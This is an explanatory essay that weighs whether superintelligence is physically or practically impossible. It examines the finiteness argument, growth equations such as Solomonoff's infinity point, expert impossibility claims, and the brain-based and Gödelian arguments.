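# Is superintelligence physically impossible, or too unlikely to worry about?

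## What superintelligence means and which claims are in dispute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that once machines began to think they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed*, 2022). Some researchers now regard the prospect as a danger to humanity. Critics have argued that nothing physical can be infinite, that no machine could outdo the human mind, or that the danger is as remote as a black hole appearing near Earth. Whether these arguments succeed depends on how superintelligence is defined and which claim each argument supports.

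### Intelligence

Some of the first AI researchers, in the 1940s and 1950s, wanted to imitate human thought. According to Russell, the field instead came to define a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its goals. By this definition, it doesn't matter how the machine works inside or whether it is conscious.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reached a similar definition from psychology. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, including Alfred Binet's "faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances" and Walter Bingham's ability to solve new problems, and looked for what they had in common. In nearly all of them, an individual deals more or less successfully with surroundings it does not fully know beforehand. Legg and Hutter therefore proposed that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a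 wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to winning consensus.

Legg and Hutter also turned the sentence into mathematics. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices this from the results and changes the guess, so the score reflects learning as well as knowledge. The intelligence of an agent π is then

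Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward available in any environment, and the weights add up to no more than one, so even a perfect agent gets a finite score. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score, but no computer can run it exactly. The measure is poorly suited to testing real systems, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes, but it makes precise the idea of a scale that continues past the human level and has a maximum.

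### Superintelligence and AGI

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine only with people. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

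The philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied the word now in general use, "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things that no individual can. Nobody, he noted, can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes his later definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not qualify because it was superhuman at chess but could do nothing else.

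Good's and Bostrom's definitions both compare a machine with people, and neither mentions infinity. Bostrom says in the same paper that physics limits how densely matter can store and process information, and that computing power cannot keep growing exponentially forever.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower standard than superintelligence. It means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the level at that of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale of performance published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, whose highest level is a system that outperforms every human. *From AGI to ASI* requires more of a superintelligence, which must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on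 a single problem with the technology of 2010. The date is fixed because people with better tools perform better, and people with no limit on their tools could build a superintelligence first and count its work as their own. This definition is about as demanding as any in use, but the abilities it requires are still finite, and the paper states outright that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

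Some critics object to using humans as the standard for machine intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison, because there is no agreed list of tasks and no agreed way to combine the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that whoever claims to have reached the level usually chooses the test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes that human performance is the natural reference point, because human abilities are themselves a collection of specialized skills. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, went furthest and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that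 by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory, yet that advantage does not protect chimpanzees from people.

These objections seriously weaken announcements that a particular system has just become AGI. They weaken the idea of superintelligence much less, because it requires a wide margin over the best people in nearly everything. People can still argue about which domains count as "domains of interest", but a vague threshold does not show that no system could far exceed it.

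### Four claims that critics run together

People who say that superintelligence is nothing to worry about may be making any of four claims.

- Superintelligence cannot exist. The authors of the AI100 report on life in 2030 came close to this when they wrote that a race of superhuman robots is probably not even possible.
- Nobody will build it in any period that matters. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fearing "overpopulation on the planet Mars".
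- It would not be dangerous. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one into them.
- Worrying about it is a poor use of effort. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, complains that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about "more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice".

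If superintelligence cannot exist, the other three claims follow: nobody will build it, it will hurt nobody, and preparing for it wastes time. The reverse does not follow, since someone may think superintelligence is possible but centuries away, or close but harmless. Good, for example, thought it was possible and wanted it soon. He opened his paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on it, but he expected it to be beneficial only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

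Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Physics and the theory of computation bear on whether superintelligence can exist. Whether anyone will build it soon enough to matter depends on engineering, money and the pace of research. Whether it would be dangerous depends on its goals and on whether people could correct it. Whether it is worth worrying about depends on all of these and on what else the same effort could achieve. An argument that uses evidence for one claim to support another therefore needs a further premise. Ng's comparison supports the view that superintelligence is far away, but people use it to argue that nobody should work on the problem now. That conclusion also requires that preparation would take less time than remains. Russell rejects this premise by arguing that if a large asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, no one would wait until 2068 to start preparing.

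People who do worry about superintelligence can make the same mistake in the opposite direction, by assuming that it must be near because it is possible, or dangerous because it is near. Russell kept possibility and timing separate in a 2022 essay. He saw no fundamental obstacle to machines that learn any task people can do, but he denied that researchers were close to building them, because they still needed conceptual breakthroughs whose timing no one could predict.

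### Two kinds of impossibility

"Impossible" has two meanings in this debate. Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out, whatever the time, money or skill available. A torch that shines for ever without a new battery or any other source of energy is physically impossible, because it would have to give out more energy than it holds. Something is practically impossible if the laws of nature allow it but people will not have the resources and methods to do it. One clerk cannot copy out every book in a town library by hand in a weekend, though no law of nature prevents the clerk from writing any one of the words.

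Physical impossibility is harder to prove than practical impossibility, because the proof must cover every machine that anyone could ever make, including those nobody has thought of. A case for practical impossibility need only cover the means people can expect to have, so it can stop holding if those means improve. For example, a library that can't scan all its books in a weekend may be able to do so with enough scanners and helpers. Showing that something is physically possible doesn't show when it will happen. Bostrom argued that studies of the physical feasibility of computer hardware show at best what people could build if they wanted to, and cannot show when they will build it.

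### Ceiling and headroom

A physically possible system may still have little room to outperform people at a given task. The ceiling on a task is the best performance any physical system could reach, and headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling.

Noughts and crosses leaves no room to improve on the best human play. The game always ends in a draw when neither side makes a mistake, and a careful child can learn never to make one, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child.

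In long multiplication, by contrast, how much room machines have to outperform people depends on whether speed and reliability count. To multiply two five-digit numbers on paper, a person must work out 25 single-digit products and add them up in the right columns, which takes minutes and sometimes goes wrong. A pocket calculator gives the correct answer in a fraction of a second. A patient person with unlimited time will usually get the right answer too, so there is almost no room for improvement if only the final answer counts. Good already thought that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people had it in imagination, but he doubted that this division was fixed, because many ideas that take imagination from an amateur chess player are routine for a master.

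Every task has a limit on how well it can be done. These limits are an argument against superintelligence only if they are at or just above the best that people can do in most of the domains people care about. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes this point about the limits of computation, which he says are no obstacle if they lie above the human level (*AI Risk Skepticism*, 2021).

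### Where the arguments come from

Several of the best-known dismissals reach the public through Russell. In a 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*, he gave three examples out of "dozens" that he said he had read in articles or heard at conferences. They are that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will, and the argument from infinity. He didn't name anyone who had made these arguments, and he introduced them as ones that "hardly merit refutation".

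Yampolskiy reprinted these three and two more of Russell's, the one about black holes and one about horses having superhuman strength but needing no safety proof. The rest of his survey sorts several dozen objections into six groups. Four of its headings closely match the four claims above: "Superintelligence is Impossible", "Too Far", "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" and "Something Else is More Important". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) published a longer survey two years later, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*.

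All three collections were compiled by people who reject the arguments in them. Yampolskiy compares the sceptics to climate change deniers and attributes their views partly to ignorance of the literature and to conflicts of interest. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", which labels each objection an error before the reader has seen it. The compilers' replies are not always better than the objections. For example, Yampolskiy answers people who give superintelligence a very small chance by saying that even the tiniest probability outweighs their doubts once it is multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe".

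The lists are good evidence that people make these arguments, but they don't reliably show the best case critics can make. It is fairer to test what critics have published themselves, which is often milder than the one-line versions. For example, Dihal, who calls herself a sceptic, agrees with Russell that a few brilliant people should study superintelligence, and she stresses "a few".

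## The argument that no physical quantity is infinite

One dismissal of superintelligence starts from the idea that nothing in the physical world is infinite. Russell reports it in a single sentence, which contains four steps:

1. No physical quantity is infinite.
2. Intelligence is a physical quantity.
3. So intelligence is finite.
4. So concern about superintelligence is overblown.

The claims about physics and intelligence need some repair, which a critic can make. Even then, the conclusion does not follow, because a finite thing can be very large.

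### Whether machines and intelligence are finite

The claim that no physical quantity is infinite may be false. Astronomers can see only a limited region of space, because light has had limited time to travel since the early universe, and nobody knows whether space goes on forever beyond that region. If it does, its volume is infinite. But the argument only needs to cover machines, and any machine that people build will occupy limited space, use limited energy and run for a limited time. Genewein and colleagues note that physics then limits both how much information the machine can hold and how fast it can compute.

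Intelligence is an odd sort of physical quantity. Two one-kilogram bags of flour weigh two kilograms, but two average chess players who consult each other don't play twice as well, and "twice as well" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the Elo ratings of chess players to show how much depends on that choice. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points a year for three years, its rating rises linearly, while its odds grow exponentially, to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times what they were.

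Some scales of ability can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that never makes a mistake at some task has an infinite mean time between failures, but its reliability as a percentage is 100.

Intelligence is therefore better treated as an ability that depends on physical resources such as memory, energy and time. These are finite, so what a machine can do with them is finite too, and the critic may conclude that intelligence is finite in this sense. But that doesn't rule out superintelligence. Mice, people and even AIXI all have finite scores on Legg and Hutter's scale, so we can't work out how intelligent machines could become just from the fact that intelligence is finite.

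### The missing premise

The argument needs a further premise to get from "intelligence is finite" to "concern is overblown". That premise could be that a superintelligence would have to be infinitely intelligent, or that the limit on intelligence is close to the human level.

A superintelligence would not have to be infinite, because it would only have to beat people by a wide margin, and human performance is finite. Speed is finite too, since nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 1.08 billion kilometres in an hour. A racehorse gallops at about 70 kilometres an hour, and an airliner cruises at about 900, nearly thirteen times as fast but less than a millionth of the speed of light. Someone in 1800 who argued that no vehicle would ever far outrun a horse, because no speed is infinite, would have been wrong even though speed does have a limit. Finite things can also be dangerous,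 as when a river rises three metres above its banks and floods a town with a finite amount of water.

The argument would work if the ceiling on intelligence were close to the human level. Whether it is depends on how well anything can perform particular tasks. We can't infer that from finiteness alone, just as we can't tell whether a lake is two metres deep or two hundred from knowing only that its depth is finite.

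Genewein and colleagues list known limits such as the speed of light, the energy that computing requires and the limits of logic, but say it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems together, partly because more computing power lets programs think faster, remember more and run in more copies. This is a judgement rather than a proof, and nearly all of them work for Google DeepMind, which builds AI.

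### Kelly's version

Kevin Kelly argues more carefully from finiteness in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium. He lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon, including that "Intelligence can be expanded without limit". He replies to this one that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is presumably finite too.

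This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence can grow forever. But neither Good's nor Bostrom's definition requires that, so the reply doesn't answer two of the main writers on the subject. Kelly then goes beyond finiteness and asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He suggests that people may already be at the maximum or just below it. He poses this premise, that the ceiling is close to the human level, as a question and does not claim that finiteness proves it.

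The question is reasonable, and Kelly partly answers it in his essay. He says that calculators already exceed people at arithmetic, search engines exceed them at memory, and machines as a class beat any individual at running and lifting. People were not at the limit in those respects. He also expects future machines to exceed human thinking in many ways. But he denies that any single machine will do everything better than people, based on his separate claim that intelligence has many dimensions, which force designers to make trade-offs.

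Kelly also found "zero evidence" that machine intelligence, as opposed to the resources spent on it, was growing exponentially. Newer evidence weakens this claim. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Ord reports that this "time horizon" has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But the measure covers only routine professional work on computers. Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon would just be perfectly reliable at that kind of work, and might still be less intelligent than a person.

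Kelly accepts that he could be wrong, that the chance of superhuman AI is above zero, and that engineers should make AI friendly. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern policy on climate change or city planning. This comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is, and we can't infer that from the fact that it would be finite.

### Superintelligence as perfect simulation

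James La Forte, in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, defends the premise that a superintelligence would have to be infinite. By superintelligence he means a system that knows things it has had no chance to test. In his example, engineers developing a new material must test it as well as simulate it, because it often has some property that their calculations left out. According to La Forte, a system that could skip the tests would need a perfectly accurate simulation of the world, which would take infinite computing power. He adds that finite computing power would not be enough, because the knowledge the system needed might lie in the part of the calculation it had to leave out.

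La Forte has a good case against a machine that is never wrong and never needs an experiment. Kelly similarly says that nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Genewein and colleagues also count the pace of real-world experiments among the limits on a superintelligence.

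But a superintelligence only has to be much better than people, who have no perfect simulation either. An engineer who finds the right alloy in ten trials is better than one who needs a thousand. Predictions can also be useful without being exact. A bridge designer can estimate the load to within a few per cent and add a safety margin. La Forte shows that a finite machine will sometimes be wrong, so people should check its answers, but he does not show that it will be wrong as often as people are.

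La Forte also accepts much of what worries people about superintelligence. He expects a "supercharged general intelligence" before long, which he compares to millions of the smartest people in a field working day and night. If it were this good in nearly every field, such a system might well pass even the demanding test that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. La Forte calls superintelligence impossible because he uses the word to mean something close to omniscience. He still expects the lesser system to disrupt the economy, so he doesn't think this impossibility protects anyone.

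### What finiteness does rule out

If capability depends on finite resources, it can't grow to infinity by some definite date. That idea comes from the mathematics of growth. Let x be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that better systems speed up AI research, so that the growth of x depends on its present level. In the simplest case, the rate of growth is proportional to x:

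dx/dt = kx

Here t is time and k is a constant. The solution is x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth, which also describes money that earns compound interest. Eventually x passes any number, but it is finite at every time t.

Now suppose that the rate of growth is proportional to the square of x:

dx/dt = kx²

The solution is x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t). At t = 1/(k·x₀), the denominator is zero and x is infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. If x₀ is 1 and k is 0.1 per year, the singularity occurs after ten years.

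| Years | x if dx/dt = kx | x if dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 22,026 | no meaningful value |

With exponential growth, x doubles every 6.9 years. With the squared equation, the first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, and the one after that takes one and a quarter. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into ten years.

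*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses "singularity" only for growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. If the rate is proportional to x·log(x), for example, x grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. Ord found that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, had preferred this equation in 2003. Kurzweil could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He agreed with the critics about infinity but still expected explosive growth.

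### Solomonoff's infinity point

Genewein and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion of such growth in self-improving AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once machines could do computer science as well as people. Let c be the size of the whole community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. The community grows as people spend money on machines, and grows faster as computing gets cheaper. Computing gets cheaper faster when more computer scientists work on it. With only the human community at work, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years. Solomonoff combined these assumptions into one equation:

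dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

A is 0.1733, which comes from the four-year doubling time, and R is the rate of spending. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. The c² in the equation produces a singularity, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He calculated that it would come after 4.62 years if R was 1, 11.11 years if R was 0.1 and 21.51 years if R was 0.01. (The equation as printed gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

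Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that when infinities occur in science, they usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He singled out the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He added that "though infinity is a bit high", the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

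Even hundredfold growth would be hard to reach. With R at 0.1, the equation has the community reaching ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity point, and a hundred times about six weeks before it. In the year between, computing would have to become a hundred times cheaper. Ord notes practical limits on how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially if it needs a new method. Those limits might well stop the growth before it reached a hundredfold, even if the physical ceiling were still far away.

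### Growth models in economics

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion output becomes infinite by a definite date. The three economists obtain the Type II explosion from a simple model of a world where AI does all the research:

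dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

A is the level of technology, and φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite at time t* = 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. If A₀ is 1, this singularity comes after 1 unit of time when φ is 1, after 10 units when φ is 0.1, and after 100 when φ is 0.01. If φ is zero, growth is exponential and the singularity never comes. If φ is below zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances.

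Research on economic growth suggests that new ideas are, on average, getting harder to find, which points to a low φ. One reason may be that researchers must learn more and more before they can contribute. Aghion and colleagues think AI might overcome this, since it could absorb far more existing knowledge. But if the remaining ideas are simply scarcer, AI "would not change what is in the pond" and would face the same shortage as people.

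Aghion and colleagues also apply the equation to intelligence alone, by modelling an AI system that improves itself. Even if its intelligence became infinite in the model, output need not become infinite too, because tasks that intelligence can't speed up would limit it. Suppose a project needs ten months of design and ten months of building. Infinitely fast design would shorten it from twenty months to ten. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of power stations, which have improved only modestly. Economic growth did not accelerate in that time. This is evidence against an explosion in output, but it doesn't show that machines cannot greatly exceed people at intellectual work.

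### Why the equations fail, and when

Ord gives a reason to expect such equations to fail before they reach infinity, wherever the physical limit lies. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but in practice one AI system has to help design, train and test the next, which takes time. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many generations fit in before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for them all to fit. If every generation takes at least a month, at most 120 fit into ten years, and 120 finite improvements add up to a finite total. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

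Ruling out infinite quantities does not rule out an explosion, because growth without a singularity can still be enormous. Suppose growth follows the squared rule in separate steps, so each generation's level is the previous level plus its square. Starting from 1, the next five generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Nobody has shown that AI would improve like this.

A ceiling has a similar effect. A ceiling C can be modelled by multiplying the right-hand side of dx/dt = kx² by (1 − x/C), so that growth slows to zero as x approaches C. In the ten-year example, with the human level set at 10 and no ceiling, x passes the human level after 9 years. With a ceiling of 1,000, it passes that level about eight days later, reaches half the ceiling soon after the tenth year and then levels off at a hundred times the human level. With a ceiling of 11, it passes the human level after about 13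 years and never gets more than a tenth above it. In both cases x stays finite, but only the ceiling of 1,000 is high enough to allow superintelligence.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in finite systems to level off in an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows at what point this will happen to AI research, because its automation has only just begun. Ord warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that growth would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. It might stop much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. People who imagine that an intelligence explosion would produce an omniscient AI have therefore also failed to ask where the limit is.

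### Good's intelligence explosion

Aghion and colleagues associate the intelligence explosion proposed by Good and the writer Vernor Vinge with "infinite intelligence in finite time". But in the passage that Ord quotes, Good concludes only that once machines design better machines, human intelligence "would be left far behind". This could be true even if machine intelligence is finite.

An explosion of this kind can also level off. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 per cent more capable, and each later improvement is half the size of the last, at 25 per cent, then 12.5 per cent, and so on. Capability would keep rising but never exceed about 2.4 times its starting level. If every generation instead improved by 50 per cent, ten generations would multiply capability by almost 58. Good went too far in calling the explosion unquestionable, because being better at design does not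 guarantee that each improvement will be as large as the last. Kelly argues that new kinds of minds also require experiments, data, and trial and error, which could slow the process or stop it early.

But an early end to the explosion would not rule out superintelligence, because Good's first machine far surpasses every person before it has designed anything. The process could also be dangerous without being explosive. Ord considers the case where AI only makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade's worth of progress. He thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an explosion.

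## The claim that no machine could match or exceed the human mind

Some critics claim outright that machines will never outdo people. The best-known example from AI researchers is in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of AI100, a hundred-year study of AI based at Stanford University. A panel of seventeen specialists wrote that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

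The sentence comes near the start of a general overview, in a paragraph contrasting AI in films and novels with AI in daily use, and the panel gave no argument for it there. The panel was studying life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so it had little reason to examine what is possible in principle. It may also have meant less than the words suggest. A "race" of robots brings to mind machines with aims of their own, and in the summary the panel claimed only that AI was not an imminent threat, because nobody had built machines with lasting goals or was likely to do so soon.

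The panel also placed pocket calculators and human brains on a single spectrum of intelligence, where they differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality but not in kind. If the difference is only one of degree, anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has to explain why machines must stop at or below the human level.

Russell took the sentence as a claim that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. He said that, as far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never claimed this in public before, and compared it to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. He suspected the motive was tribalism, a wish to defend the field against attack, but gave no evidence for this. He also asked what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain".

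Russell meant this as a rhetorical question, but one answer is that a law of nature could limit how well any physical system can think, and that the limit could lie near the human level. Physicists have found laws that set similar limits on other things.

### When experts have called something impossible

Without an argument, the AI100 sentence has only the panel's authority behind it. Expert verdicts of impossibility have a mixed record.

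On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own later account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while waiting to cross a street.

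Rutherford reached his verdict because experimenters at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them, which used far more energy than it released. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so nearly every proton missed. Szilard proposed using neutrons, which have no charge. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off energy and two more neutrons, each of those could split another nucleus, and the number of nuclei splitting would double at every step. About eighty doublings would be enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not yet know which element would behave like this, or whether any would. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium nuclei split, and Enrico Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues started the first reactor in December 1942.

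Rutherford was right about proton beams, but he wrongly assumed that what was true of the methods of 1933 would be true of any method anyone might find. No law of physics ruled out atomic power, and physicists already knew that nuclei held a great deal of energy.

Some claims of impossibility have held up. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle, trisect the angle or double the cube, three ancient problems in geometry. Physicists established in the 1840s that energy can't be created, which rules out a machine that does work forever without fuel. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can trisect every angle or double the cube with ruler and compass, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the same for squaring the circle in 1882. The academy judged correctly before anyone had these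 results, so a long run of failures can be a good guide to what is impossible, though each question remained unsettled until someone found the law or the proof.

The ban on travelling faster than light had a law behind it from the start. In Einstein's theory of relativity, an object of mass m moving at speed v has the energy

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light this is about 7 times the energy of the object at rest, and at 99.99% it is about 71 times. It grows without limit as v approaches c, so no engine can push the object all the way. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured particles that seemed to arrive 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Most physicists expected a mistake, and the team later found a badly connected cable.

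The verdicts of impossibility that have lasted are based on a named law or a proof that applies to every possible device, whereas Rutherford based his on the devices he knew. These famous cases don't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember dramatic mistakes better than dull successes. The lack of a law against something also doesn't make it possible. Szilard's chain reaction, for example, would not have worked if no element had released enough neutrons.

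Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon declared that machines could already think, learn and create, and he expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes this passage as a warning.

### The existence argument from the brain

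The main argument that superintelligence is physically possible starts from the one system known to have human intelligence:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it produces human intelligence.
2. So the laws of nature allow physical systems with human intelligence.
3. Evolution shaped the brain under limits that would not bind an engineer.
4. So the laws of nature probably allow systems that are more intelligent than people.

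Human-level intelligence is almost certainly physically possible, because billions of people have it. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does part of our thinking can reject this argument.

It is less certain that a machine could exceed the human mind than that it could match it, but the brain evolved under many limits. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain has to run on what a person can eat, which for most of human history meant what people could hunt or gather. It is made of materials that living cells can grow, so nerves carry signals through salty fluid rather than along copper wire or glass fibre. Each evolutionary change had to work immediately in a living animal, so there was no chance to start again with a better design. Natural selection also favoured survival and reproduction, and mathematical ability only indirectly. It would be a strange coincidence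 if a brain shaped by these limits were also the best thinking system that physics allows.

A machine could exceed people without any new way of thinking. A system as good as the best physicist at physics, the best lawyer at law, and so on through every field would have a range no person has ever had. Greater speed would add to its advantage. Whether it would greatly exceed people depends on how much each task allows for improvement over the best human performance, and the existence argument doesn't settle that.

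Like any argument about physical possibility, this one also does not show when or how anyone could build such a system. For example, people watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can think as well as a person. To conclude that a digital computer could too, we must also assume that it could carry out whatever the brain does that matters for its performance. If that assumption is false, a machine that matches people might need other hardware, perhaps even living nerve cells. That would be a serious setback for today's AI companies, but it wouldn't make superintelligence physically impossible.

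The serious arguments for impossibility all dispute that a computer could be made to do what a brain does. John Lucas and Roger Penrose deny that human thought is computation at all. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that anyone can describe the mind in mathematics that a computer could run. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is computation, but deny that anyone can find the right program by training it on human behaviour.

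### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments comes from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and the rules are exact enough for a machine to apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

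He did this by giving every statement and every proof a number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about proofs. He then built a sentence G that means "This system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

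In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this to argue that no machine can equal the mind. A computer that does mathematics works like a formal system, he said, so there is a sentence G that it can't prove, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. He thought the same reasoning applied to any machine. Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some undiscovered physics that no computer can imitate.

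The argument depends on the person being able to see that G is true. In 1960, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given what is now the standard reply. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe this of the small systems in textbooks, but Lucas needs it for a system that matches everything a human mathematician can do, and nobody could check anything so large. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 the philosopher Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

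People also make mistakes and correct them, and machines can be built to do the same. Gödel's theorem limits a system that must output only proved truths. It does not stop a machine from guessing, testing its guesses and sometimes being wrong. Turing made this point in 1947, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people have blind spots of the same kind. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, though anyone else can assert it consistently. This is not evidence that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers.

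Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the machine's failure would be very narrow. A system that could not prove its own G would still be superintelligent if it could prove thousands of theorems that no mathematician can reach and design better medicines than any chemist. And if the brain does use some undiscovered physics, engineers might one day use it too, so Penrose's view leaves Russell's question about arrangements of atoms unanswered.

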